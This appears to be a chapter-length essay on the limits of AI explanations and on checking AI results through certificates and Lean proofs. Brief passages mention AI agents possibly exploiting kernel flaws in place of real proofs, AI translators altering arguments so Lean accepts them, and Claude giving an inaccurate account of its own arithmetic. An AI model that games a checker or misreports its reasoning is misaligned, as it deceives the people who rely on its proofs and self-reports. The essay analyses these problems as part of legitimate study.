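In one consultation, MYCIN prompted the doctor to say whether the patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor typed WHY, and MYCIN responded that the answer would help establish whether the patient's immune system was suppressed. After two more WHYs, the doctor learned that this was relevant to whether the patient had received steroids, and that steroids in a patient with bacterial meningitis suggested *E. coli* or one of two other bacteria.

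Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, explains that MYCIN treated WHY as a request for the rule that needed the information. It could not tell a doctor why the rule was correct. Clancey noticed how much was missing when he built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but MYCIN did not contain this explanation. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he understood every word of the rule but not why it was right. Wallis and Shortliffe attribute such omissions to efficiency, since experts already know the mechanisms and the program can work without them.

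The reason for a rule matters most in unusual cases. Suppose a child has a dangerous infection and tetracycline is the only available drug that would treat it. A doctor who knows that the harm is discoloured teeth may well accept that harm. If she knew only the rule, she couldn't tell whether breaking it would discolour the child's teeth or kill him.

Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical reason. It tried the rules for a given question in the order people had entered them, so the true explanation for why it asked about alcohol before steroids could be that one rule had a lower number.

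A convincing reason can also be false. Teachers long used the idea of bacteria "eating glucose" to help medical students remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Clancey reports that biologists have discredited this explanation, but the sign is still useful, so a doctor who believed the explanation could still diagnose patients correctly.

### How XPLAIN supplied reasons

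William Swartout tried to fill the gap with a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. The useful dose is close to the poisonous one, so the program lowered the dose for patients who were likely to be sensitive. The original version could report that it had set the "factor of reduction" for high blood calcium to 0.75, but not what calcium had to do with the heart. The programmers had known the reason, but the program didn't need it to run. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

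His solution, which Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, describes in full, was to have a computer write the advice program from medical knowledge and keep a record of how it did so. People gave XPLAIN two kinds of knowledge. The "domain model" contained causal facts. For example, both digitalis and low potassium increase the heart's "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its normal pacemaker, and this can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous rhythm. The "domain principles" were general methods, such as giving less of a drug to a patient who has some other condition that adds to the drug's dangers. XPLAIN then worked as follows:

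1. It broke the goal of giving digitalis into smaller goals, one of which was to anticipate poisoning.
2. It looked up the principle for anticipating poisoning.
3. It searched the domain model for conditions that fitted the principle, and found low potassium and high calcium.
4. It wrote an instruction for each, such as "If potassium is low, reduce the dose".
5. It saved the principle and the causal facts along with the instruction.

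When a doctor asked why the finished program needed the potassium level, it could print the saved facts about potassium, digitalis and fibrillation. This is an epistemic explanation in the ISO/IEC sense, because it is about the heart. It is also faithful, because XPLAIN had derived the instruction from those facts.

But the explanation was only as good as the information people had entered. If someone had wrongly entered that low sodium increases automaticity, XPLAIN would have written a dose reduction for low sodium and produced an equally fluent justification for it. Its developers also supplied any numerical weights it needed, so a doctor who wondered why the dose should fall by a quarter and not by half would have had to ask them. By 1993 Clancey preferred to treat justifications like these as a record of why people had designed the program as they did, including what was wrong with the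 previous version, and no longer as objective proof that a rule is correct.

Developers of a neural network have no such record of medical reasons to print. The hope is that a good enough explanation of the network will still reveal them, because a network that predicts a disease well must have learned something about the disease.

### From the model to the world

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this hope rests on a missing step. They describe a chain with two links:

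f ← h ← g

Here f is the phenomenon (such as the way a disease affects the lungs), h is the trained model, and g is the explanation. The model approximates the phenomenon, and the explanation approximates the model. People test the first approximation by comparing the model's results with what happened to the patients, and the second by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison shows whether the model reaches its results in the same way that the phenomenon produces its outcomes. Oh and Jin argue that this would be true even if the model and the explanation were both perfect.

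For example, a barometer's needle falls before storms, so people can forecast with it. Someone who opens the case can describe accurately how it works: the air squeezes a sealed metal box, a spring resists, and a lever moves the needle. Even if that description is entirely faithful and the barometer never fails, the mechanism it describes isn't how the atmosphere works. Pushing the needle down by hand would change the forecast but not the weather, because the needle doesn't cause storms. People know this from what they know about weather, and they could not have learned it by studying the barometer more closely.

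Oh and Jin work through three cases, in which the model agrees with the phenomenon more and more widely.

### A shortcut that fails elsewhere

The first case comes from early in the pandemic, when several teams reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. The 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific publications and from websites, while the 112,120 negative ones came from one American hospital. The classifier of "criminal" faces had the same flaw, because the images for each label came from a different source.

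The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources, but they lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked for innocent explanations for the drop. Publications might show unusually clear cases, so they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, as it did when they used simpler models. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did badly on the first collection, although the Spanish X-rays all came from one region.

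Heat maps suggested what had gone wrong. They sometimes marked the lungs, but they often marked the edges of the picture, added arrows, and the letters marking the patient's left or right side. To test this, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. When they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times instead, at most four of the swaps had a larger effect.

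Oh and Jin point out that the maps showed the letters the same way they showed cloudy patches in the lungs. Nothing in a map distinguished a bad reason from a good one. Researchers could tell the difference because they knew that the two collections used different lettering and that radiologists don't diagnose COVID-19 from letters.

### A shortcut that works everywhere

A test at another hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there, and DeGrave and colleagues found that some shortcuts still work at other hospitals. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative cases in both of their X-ray collections. Neural networks could also tell a patient's sex at new hospitals, so if more men than women are infected, a network could use sex to predict COVID-19 anywhere. They concluded that genuine signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

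In their second case, Oh and Jin suppose that sick patients are always in one position and healthy patients in another, at every hospital researchers can reach. One model responds to the disease and another to the position.

| Patient | In the available data? | Model that responds to the disease | Model that responds to the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, in the usual position for the sick | Yes | Sick | Sick |
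| Healthy, in the usual position for the healthy | Yes | Healthy | Healthy |
| Sick, in the usual position for the healthy | No | Sick | Healthy |
| Healthy, in the usual position for the sick | No | Healthy | Sick |

The two models give the same results for every available patient, and testing them on more patients of the same two kinds would not reveal a difference. A patient of a missing kind would, but researchers have to create or find one. They could edit an X-ray to add signs of disease without changing the position, or find a ward where staff put everyone in the same position, but they would first need to suspect that a model is relying on position.

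This case is also a strong argument for explanations. We can't tell the two models apart by their track records, but we can with a faithful explanation, because it would mark the shoulders for one and the lungs for the other. DeGrave and colleagues conclude from their results that hospitals should not use such models without explainable AI. Oh and Jin would add that somebody still has to know the shoulders are irrelevant.

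### A perfect model

In the third case, the model uses no shortcut and gives the right result for every possible input. Oh and Jin again imagine two such models. One works the same way as the phenomenon, and the other reaches the same results by a different route, much as a language model can add 36 and 59 correctly without carrying the 1. Suppose two scientists each have one of these models with a faithful explanation of it, and each takes the explanation as a description of nature. Only the scientist with the first model will be right, but both have the same grounds for their beliefs, so Oh and Jin conclude that the first scientist is just lucky.

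They overstate the point when they claim that credentials "equally satisfied when the belief is false" cannot justify a true belief. Ordinary evidence is often like that. An X-ray system's flag looks the same whether or not the patient is ill, yet it can raise the probability of disease from 10% to 50%. Similarly, a perfect model with a faithful explanation could make a theory about the phenomenon more probable without proving it. Suppose researchers had examined 100 reliable models of things they already understood, and 80 of the models worked in the same way as the thing itself. A faithful explanation of the next model would then be decent evidence of how the thing it models works. But researchers could get the figure of 80 only because they already understood the things being modeled. So a weaker conclusion still holds, which is that researchers can't tell from a model and its explanation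 alone how much weight to give them.

Designers can also build known causes into a model, for example by making it measure the cloudiness of the lungs first and base the diagnosis only on that measurement. A faithful explanation will then describe a real connection. Oh and Jin accept this, and that it rules out shortcuts such as positioning. They reply that the designers put the connection there themselves, as the people who filled XPLAIN's domain model did. The network may also still measure cloudiness in a way that doesn't correspond to anything in the lungs.

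### When it is enough to predict

The philosopher Emily Sullivan is more hopeful about what people can learn from opaque models. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) summarises her view that the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it models, rather than our ignorance of its inner workings. A model can explain how something *possibly* happens. With enough scientific evidence for the link, people may be able to explain how it *actually* happens.

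This is closer to Oh and Jin's position than it looks. They also accept that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis, and deny only that the model's reliability and the explanation's faithfulness can establish it as fact. They go further than Sullivan in thinking that a hypothesis needs some outside support, such as an existing theory or a feasible experiment, even to be worth taking seriously. That seems right for the COVID-19 networks. The heat map could suggest that the letters on the film cause the disease, but no one would spend money on testing that hypothesis.

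A reliabilist would reply instead that belief in a prediction is justified if the process that produced it is usually right, and Oh and Jin agree. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can rely on a barometer without knowing how it works. But a doctor usually also wants to know what will happen if she gives a drug or sends a patient home, and her decision may change the process that made the predictions accurate.

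### The patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each feature a weight. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the researchers still decided not to use neural networks on patients.

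Another method in the project produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than other patients. Suppose that 5 in 100 died under intensive care, that 20 in 100 would have died at home, and that the rate for all patients was 11 in 100. A model that gives asthma patients a risk of 5% is accurate as long as hospitals keep treating them the same way. If a hospital sends them home because of that prediction, 20 in 100 will die instead of 5.

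The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern from the same data. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining the networks without the patients who had asthma, but they worried about other patterns they didn't know about. For instance, if pregnant women had also received intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers chose it because they could see the weight for asthma and change it.

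Caruana and colleagues later returned to the problem with 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died, and a type of model that is both readable and accurate:

g(risk) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The function g converts a probability into a score, which the model calculates by adding terms to a starting value, β₀. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the score. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. With 46 features and 10 pairs, a doctor could look through all 56 graphs. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than that of logistic regression (0.843) or random forests (0.846), which combine many decision trees.

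The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more intensive care. They recommend that experts investigate such graphs and, if the suspicion is right, remove or redraw them. This makes the model safer, but the data contain hardly any patients with asthma who were sent home, so an expert who redraws the asthma graph has to estimate their risk from medical knowledge.

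Whether a reason is good also depends on how people want to use the result. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under existing care. The model needs repair only before doctors use it to choose treatments.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Everyone who reads that asthma protects people from pneumonia will be suspicious. When a model works with images, the explanation is a coloured picture, and a bad reason may be much harder to notice there if the reader doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by planting shortcuts. They trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, assess X-rays of knees and recognise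 breeds of dog. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of images, such as the hands of children before puberty.

To test whether a network relied on the shortcut, they added the planted signal to images the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of those images switched to the class the signal was planted in, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every combination of signal and class.

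When the image contained the tag, the heat maps of the networks that relied on it marked it. On the X-rays of hands, their average similarity to an ideal map, which would mark only the tag, was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the maps of normal networks also tended to mark the tag, with similarities between 0.46 and 0.61. So a marked tag is enough reason to run an experiment, like the one with the swapped letters, but not yet to reject the model. None of the methods worked reliably for the blurred background. When the images did not contain the signal, the explanations did not conclusively show that anything was wrong.

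The same paper reports a study in which 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Without explanations, the median rating for a network that relied on a shortcut was 4. Explanations without a warning about shortcuts lowered it to 3, which is still not a rejection. Among people who had been warned, only those given TCAV, one of the three types of explanation, rejected the network, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a model's results depend on a concept that the user chooses, such as stripes, so it can hardly reveal a shortcut that the user hasn't thought of.

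*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a response from the same year, disputes this bleak verdict. It proposes a common measure for comparing different kinds of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and contends that some of them may be effective.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before training a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a network can tell COVID-19 X-rays from the others better than chance, the property is a potential shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals assembled. This method is more systematic than having a doctor inspect heat maps, but it can find only the shortcuts that somebody has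 built a detector for.

A fall in performance at a new hospital can reveal a problem before anyone has guessed what the shortcut is. In the COVID-19 study, the fall showed that something was wrong, the heat maps suggested possible shortcuts, and swapping the letters confirmed one of them. A hospital can run these checks in the same order. But a shortcut such as positioning would work everywhere, so performance would not fall, and the hospital would have to start from a list of possible shortcuts.

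### Why it is easier to refute than to confirm

One good experiment can refute the claim that a model diagnoses COVID-19 only from the lungs. If swapping two letters on the films changes the result, the claim is false. To confirm it, researchers would have to rule out every other feature that tends to occur with the disease, including those nobody has thought of. Refuting the claim also takes less knowledge. Anyone can see that a letter on a film doesn't make a patient ill, but establishing what a cloudy patch in the lung means takes years of research.

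A result can be true even if the reason given for it is wrong, so the doctor still has to examine the patient in some other way. A surprising reason isn't always a bad one either, and someone who deletes every pattern that conflicts with her expectations may miss a discovery. The researchers who found the asthma rule learned something true about intensive care because they asked where the pattern came from.

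To confirm that a model's reason is a good one, people need evidence of the following kinds from outside the model:

- *Established theory* can explain why the feature should go with the outcome. Doctors know why fluid in the lungs looks white on an X-ray, and they know of no way for lettering to cause an infection. A plausible story is not enough, as the bacteria that "eat glucose" show.
- *Experiments on the phenomenon* change something in the world and record what happens. Swapping letters on an X-ray is an experiment on the model, and it can show only what the model uses. To find out whether low potassium really makes digitalis more dangerous, researchers have to study hearts.
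- *Tests on changed data* separate the proposed reason from its rivals. Researchers can use X-rays from other hospitals, edited images, or a ward where every patient has the same position. The change has to break the link between the disease and the suspected shortcut, because otherwise the test only adds more cases of the same kind.

Sometimes researchers can't get the best evidence. To measure directly how dangerous pneumonia is for untreated patients with asthma, they would have to send some of them home at random. Caruana and colleagues note that changing patients' care to collect better data is usually unethical, so researchers have to rely on the records they have and on what doctors already know about asthma.

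## Check the result without relying on the explanation

Some results need no explanation because anyone can check them directly. If an AI system reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97, we can multiply the two numbers to confirm it. This check works whether the system found the numbers by searching, guessing or remembering, and even if its stated reasoning is as inaccurate as Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59.

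A certificate is extra output that a simple, trusted procedure can use to check that a result is correct. If a system outputs "8,051 is not prime" with the factors 83 and 97, the factors are a certificate, because the reader can check the result with one multiplication. Without them, the reader would have to trust the system or start dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on. The multiplication doesn't show that 83 and 97 are themselves prime, which is a separate claim.

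### Certifying algorithms

An algorithm that supplies a certificate with every result is a certifying algorithm. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2011), in *Certifying Algorithms*, describe the certificate, or witness, as an easily verified proof that no bug has compromised this particular output. A certifying algorithm gives the user a result and a witness, and the user needs a checker:

- The *result* y is the program's answer for an input x.
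- The *witness* w is the evidence that this answer is right.
- The *checker* is a separate program that receives x, y and w, and accepts them only if w is a valid witness for y.

Suppose a teacher wants to split a class into two groups so that no two pupils who quarrel end up together. We can draw a point for each pupil and a line between each pair who quarrel, then ask whether we can colour the points with two colours so that every line joins points of different colours. An ordinary program only answers yes or no. When the answer is yes, a certifying program also gives the colouring, which the checker tests by looking at every line once.

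It supports a "no" with an odd cycle, which is a closed loop with an odd number of lines. The simplest is a triangle. If Ann, Ben and Carla all quarrel with one another, two of them must share a colour, however many other pupils there are. In a longer odd loop, the colours have to alternate, and the last point ends up between a red neighbour and a blue one, so neither colour works. Mehlhorn notes in the lecture slides *Certifying Algorithms* that a simple change to the standard algorithm is enough to produce these witnesses.

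Another old example is the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others. For 30 and 84, a certifying program might answer 6 and add that 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. The checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation is correct. Any number that divides both 30 and 84 also divides 3 × 30 − 84, which is 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

Mehlhorn sets three conditions for a witness. A valid one must exist exactly when the result is correct, the argument that it proves the result must be elementary, and deciding whether a given witness is valid must be trivial. If all this holds, the user gets the following guarantee:

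if the checker accepts (x, y, w), then y = f(x)

where f is the function that the program is supposed to compute. The guarantee covers this one input and depends on the checker being correct. The program may well be wrong about the next input, but then the checker will reject its result. A rejection tells the user less than an acceptance, because a program that answers 6 with the wrong multipliers has given a correct result and an invalid witness.

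Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues point out in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* that the checker is usually much simpler than the algorithm, and that users have to trust only the checker. Developers can therefore concentrate on proving the checker correct. Mehlhorn notes that a supplier can even keep the program secret and publish only the checker. Certificates therefore work for secret programs as well as for those that are hard to understand.

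For most AI systems, nobody can write down f. Arithmetic defines the greatest common divisor of 30 and 84, but no known formula turns the pixels of the chest X-ray into the patient's true condition. A checker with access to the model's parameters could confirm that the model's formula gives 0.93, but would have nothing to compare the label "diseased" with.

### How Lean checks a proof

Many mathematical results have no certificate as short as a triangle. To show that an equation has no solutions, for example, we can't try every number. But people can write out a proof so completely that a computer can check each step. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, is the tool that most of the recent AI work uses. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it separates building a proof from checking it:

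1. Somebody writes the claim in Lean's language, with definitions of every term in it.
2. They add a proof script, often made of short commands called tactics.
3. Lean runs the script and produces a proof object, which spells out the whole argument in basic logic.
4. A small program called the kernel checks the proof object.

A mistake in the script or the tactics can't get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this as an example of certificates, where a small trusted kernel checks proofs that nobody has to trust. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* also calls the Lean proofs that accompany its results certificates. The reader should also confirm that the proof has no gaps, which authors can mark with the word "sorry", and uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

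The kernel itself can have flaws. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, and Lean wrongly accepted it. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the underlying flaw. Nanoda, an independent checker, had also accepted the disproof because Kumar's week-old copy had a different flaw, which has since been corrected.

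In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) says he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. He adds that other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had such flaws too. De Moura still recommends a second checker, since it took two separate flaws to get the false proof past both. Paulson's observation is weak evidence against that advice, because people had found very few serious flaws in Lean's kernel before 2026 and the other checkers therefore had few chances to catch one.

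Since then the developers have added more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's supervision. "Consistent" means that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. The official kernel checked that proof, which makes the argument slightly circular. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have bugs, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bugs.

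In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts how people used con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Some people had wondered whether AI agents might exploit a flaw in a kernel instead of finding a real proof. Breitner calls that concern theoretical because he has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked.

### Check what the theorem says

A kernel checks that a proof supports the formal statement in the file, but not that the statement is the one people care about. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Someone might plausibly write this in Lean as a claim about all "natural numbers", but in Lean these include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that formal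 statement is false.

Anyone who tried to prove the statement would soon notice that mistake. A mistake that leaves the statement true but too weak is more dangerous. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 50 − 80 = 0. Suppose a bank asks for a proof that its software never lets a balance fall below zero, and the programmer writes balances as natural numbers. The statement is then true of any software, even software that pays out 80 from an account holding 50, and the kernel will accept a correct proof of it.

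Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem from the one the paper claims to prove. In autumn 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, many of them with Lean files. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary. OpenAI never described the file as a proof of the main theorem, so the mistake would be the reader's if they saw the word "Lean" and assumed that the file covered everything.

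The written argument can also differ from the formal one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing liquids and gases, can blow up. It shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof. An AI system asked to translate a written proof into Lean may change the argument to produce code that Lean accepts. If the formal statement is right, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it does not show that the written steps are sound, so readers could learn a faulty argument from the written proof.

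Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in every case, and that the task is even harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem no program can solve. The result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent people from checking a single two-line statement. But the amount of checking needed varies widely, as three proofs from 2026 illustrate.

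### Fermat's Last Theorem

Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor took another year to repair. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents turned a simplified version of the argument into a complete Lean proof over 11 days in August 2026. The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics.

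According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents checked one another's intermediate statements and found several that were false. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that a certain case was fine, and another found a counterexample by calculating that case. Such mistakes could waste the agents' time, but they couldn't make the final theorem false, because Lean would not have accepted a proof of the false lemma.

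The agents' platform checked each theorem separately, assuming the theorems it relied on were true. Two theorems could therefore rely on each other and both pass, even though neither had been proved. When the platform marked the final theorem "Proved", one agent therefore warned the team that an independent recheck of the whole structure was still to come. In the finished version, Lean and two external checkers checked everything from the axioms to the final theorem, and one of the external checkers, Comparator, confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib. Buzzard had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores to run the code himself.

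People can rely on the theorem without reading the 13 million lines. Its statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a wrong definition of an advanced concept elsewhere in those lines could not change what the theorem means.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same as before. Finite simple groups are the basic pieces of all finite groups. By the classification theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which covers some 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker use the proof's history to study the role of trust and consensus in mathematics.

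Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a Lean proof of 43.1 million lines. The work exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were misprints, mistakes in tables or missing conditions, but 34 were noteworthy, and the most substantial concerned a key step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, proves the theorem by a different route. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) says that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Experts had believed a true theorem because of a faulty proof, just as a doctor can rely on a useful sign for a mistaken reason.

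Lean's kernel checked every logical step here too, but the statement is much harder to read than Fermat's. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what it means, including those of the sporadic groups, and he has met nobody who claims to have checked these carefully. He thinks the best evidence for the statement is that the agents managed to prove it. This is a good argument that no definition leaves a real group off the list, because the statement would then be false and the kernel would have rejected any proof. But if a definition were loose enough to admit extra groups, the claim that every simple group is on the list could still be true, and a proof of it would pass.

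### The matrix multiplication exponent

A matrix is a table of numbers. The ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4. With that exponent, doubling n multiplies the work by only about 4.8.

The proof needs an upper bound, showing that methods can get this fast, and a lower bound, showing that none can be faster. Upper bounds are often easier to check because people can test the method directly. A user in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* tested a multiplication formula from the AI system AlphaEvolve by expanding it with ordinary algebra and comparing it with the standard product. Testing individual methods can't prove a lower bound, because the proof has to rule out every possible method, including those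 nobody has thought of.

Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, compares the paper with its Lean statement. The Lean theorem is that the exponent equals 9/4 for programs that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The paper's theorem also allows division, and adds that for every n of at least 2, any such calculation needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. The Lean proof doesn't cover that bound, so anyone who cites it is relying on the written argument. Anyone who cites the exponent can rely on the Lean proof, because leaving out division makes little difference to the exponent. Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that division can't help over infinite number systems. Several mathematicians have also proved the upper bound on the exponent again by their own methods.

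### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

Mathematicians faced this situation before AI wrote such proofs. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs, and Johan Commelin led a team that checked it in Lean. The team verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it, according to a presentation from Lean (2026). Scholze compared the proof to a thick jungle and Lean to an assistant that helped find a way through.

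Mathematicians already had Wiles's explanation of Fermat's Last Theorem. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise the theorem, says that we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's proof, but a lot about what formalisation can now do. Anthropic suggests that formal proofs may be the only feasible way to keep up with the amount of mathematics that AI produces, but doesn't think they should replace accounts that people can follow.

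People who know only that a theorem is true can use it in other proofs, but they miss whatever else its proof contains. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside mathematicians found a second discovery in the 9/4 paper that nobody at OpenAI had noticed. While proving the main result, the model had also proved a new lower bound on how hard it is to test whether all the items in a list are different. Experts are also writing explanations for one another. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, explained the upper bound within a month.

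The 2020 ISO/IEC report called for understanding that goes beyond observing that a system seems to work. A checked proof also goes beyond that observation. It gives the reader about the strongest reason available to believe a single result, even if it doesn't help the reader understand how the system found that result.

### Models that prove their own answers

Ordinary training rewards a model for right answers but not for certificates that prove them. In 2024, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum proposed training a model to produce both, and called the result a self-proving model. The model must prove each answer to a verifier, which is a fixed, handwritten program. The verifier may send several queries before it accepts, which makes the exchange an interactive proof. They tested this on greatest common divisors, where the model can prove an answer by giving the multipliers, such as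 3 and −1 for 30 and 84.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that their two requirements differ in strength. The verifier must resist false claims from every possible model, including one designed to deceive it. But researchers measure how often the trained model convinces the verifier only on a sample of typical questions. Suppose the model answers 980 of 1,000 questions correctly and proves 900 of those answers. The user can believe the 900. The other 100 include 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and the user can't tell which are which, but at least knows which 100 to treat with caution. An accuracy of 98% alone would not reveal where the errors might be. (Other researchers have used interactive proofs for a model's accuracy overall, which is a different kind of claim.)

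The main limitation is that people have to write the verifier, so they need a precise definition of a right answer. Hammond and Adam-Day's *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) explores using trained models as verifiers, which could work on questions where nobody can write one. But a trained verifier may make mistakes that no one foresees, so the user again has to ask about its track record. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* puts a person in the verifier's place and notes that earlier guarantees of this kind assumed an ideal verifier and independent rounds of questioning. A doctor at the end of a night shift may be too tired to check well, and if she misunderstands a point in one round, she'll probably misunderstand it in the next, so the rounds aren't independent.

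### Where checks run out

Computer code is close to mathematics, because people can specify what a program should do and prove that it does so. Suppose a hospital has a proof that its dosing program always multiplies the child's weight in kilograms by 15 mg. The proof covers every possible weight, which testing can't do. But if a nurse enters 40 for a child who weighs 40 lb, the program will give a dose of 600 mg instead of about 270 mg. The proof doesn't show that the weight entered is correct, or that 15 mg per kilogram is the right guideline.

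When a language model supports a claim with a citation, the reader can open the source. A computer can confirm that a quotation appears there word for word, but a person or another model has to judge whether a paraphrase is accurate. Either way, the check shows only that the source contains the claim. The source may be mistaken, or the model may have left out other sources that contradict it.

The best check on a diagnosis may come after the doctor receives it. For a suspected tumour, a surgeon can take a tissue sample, or biopsy, for a pathologist to examine. This check doesn't depend on the model and is usually much more reliable than a second look at the scan, though the needle may miss the tumour. But doctors can't take a biopsy from everyone. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the system flagged 90 healthy patients and missed 10 sick ones. If the hospital takes biopsies only from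 the 180 flagged patients, it will find the 90 false alarms but none of the 10 missed cases.

When a forecast is made, there is no outcome to check it against. If a system puts the chance of a flood next week at 30%, the town has to decide today whether to move people out. Even next week's weather won't show whether 30% was right, because 30% is compatible with both a flood and no flood. Over several years, people can check the system's track record by seeing whether floods followed about 30 in 100 such forecasts, but that won't show whether this forecast was right.

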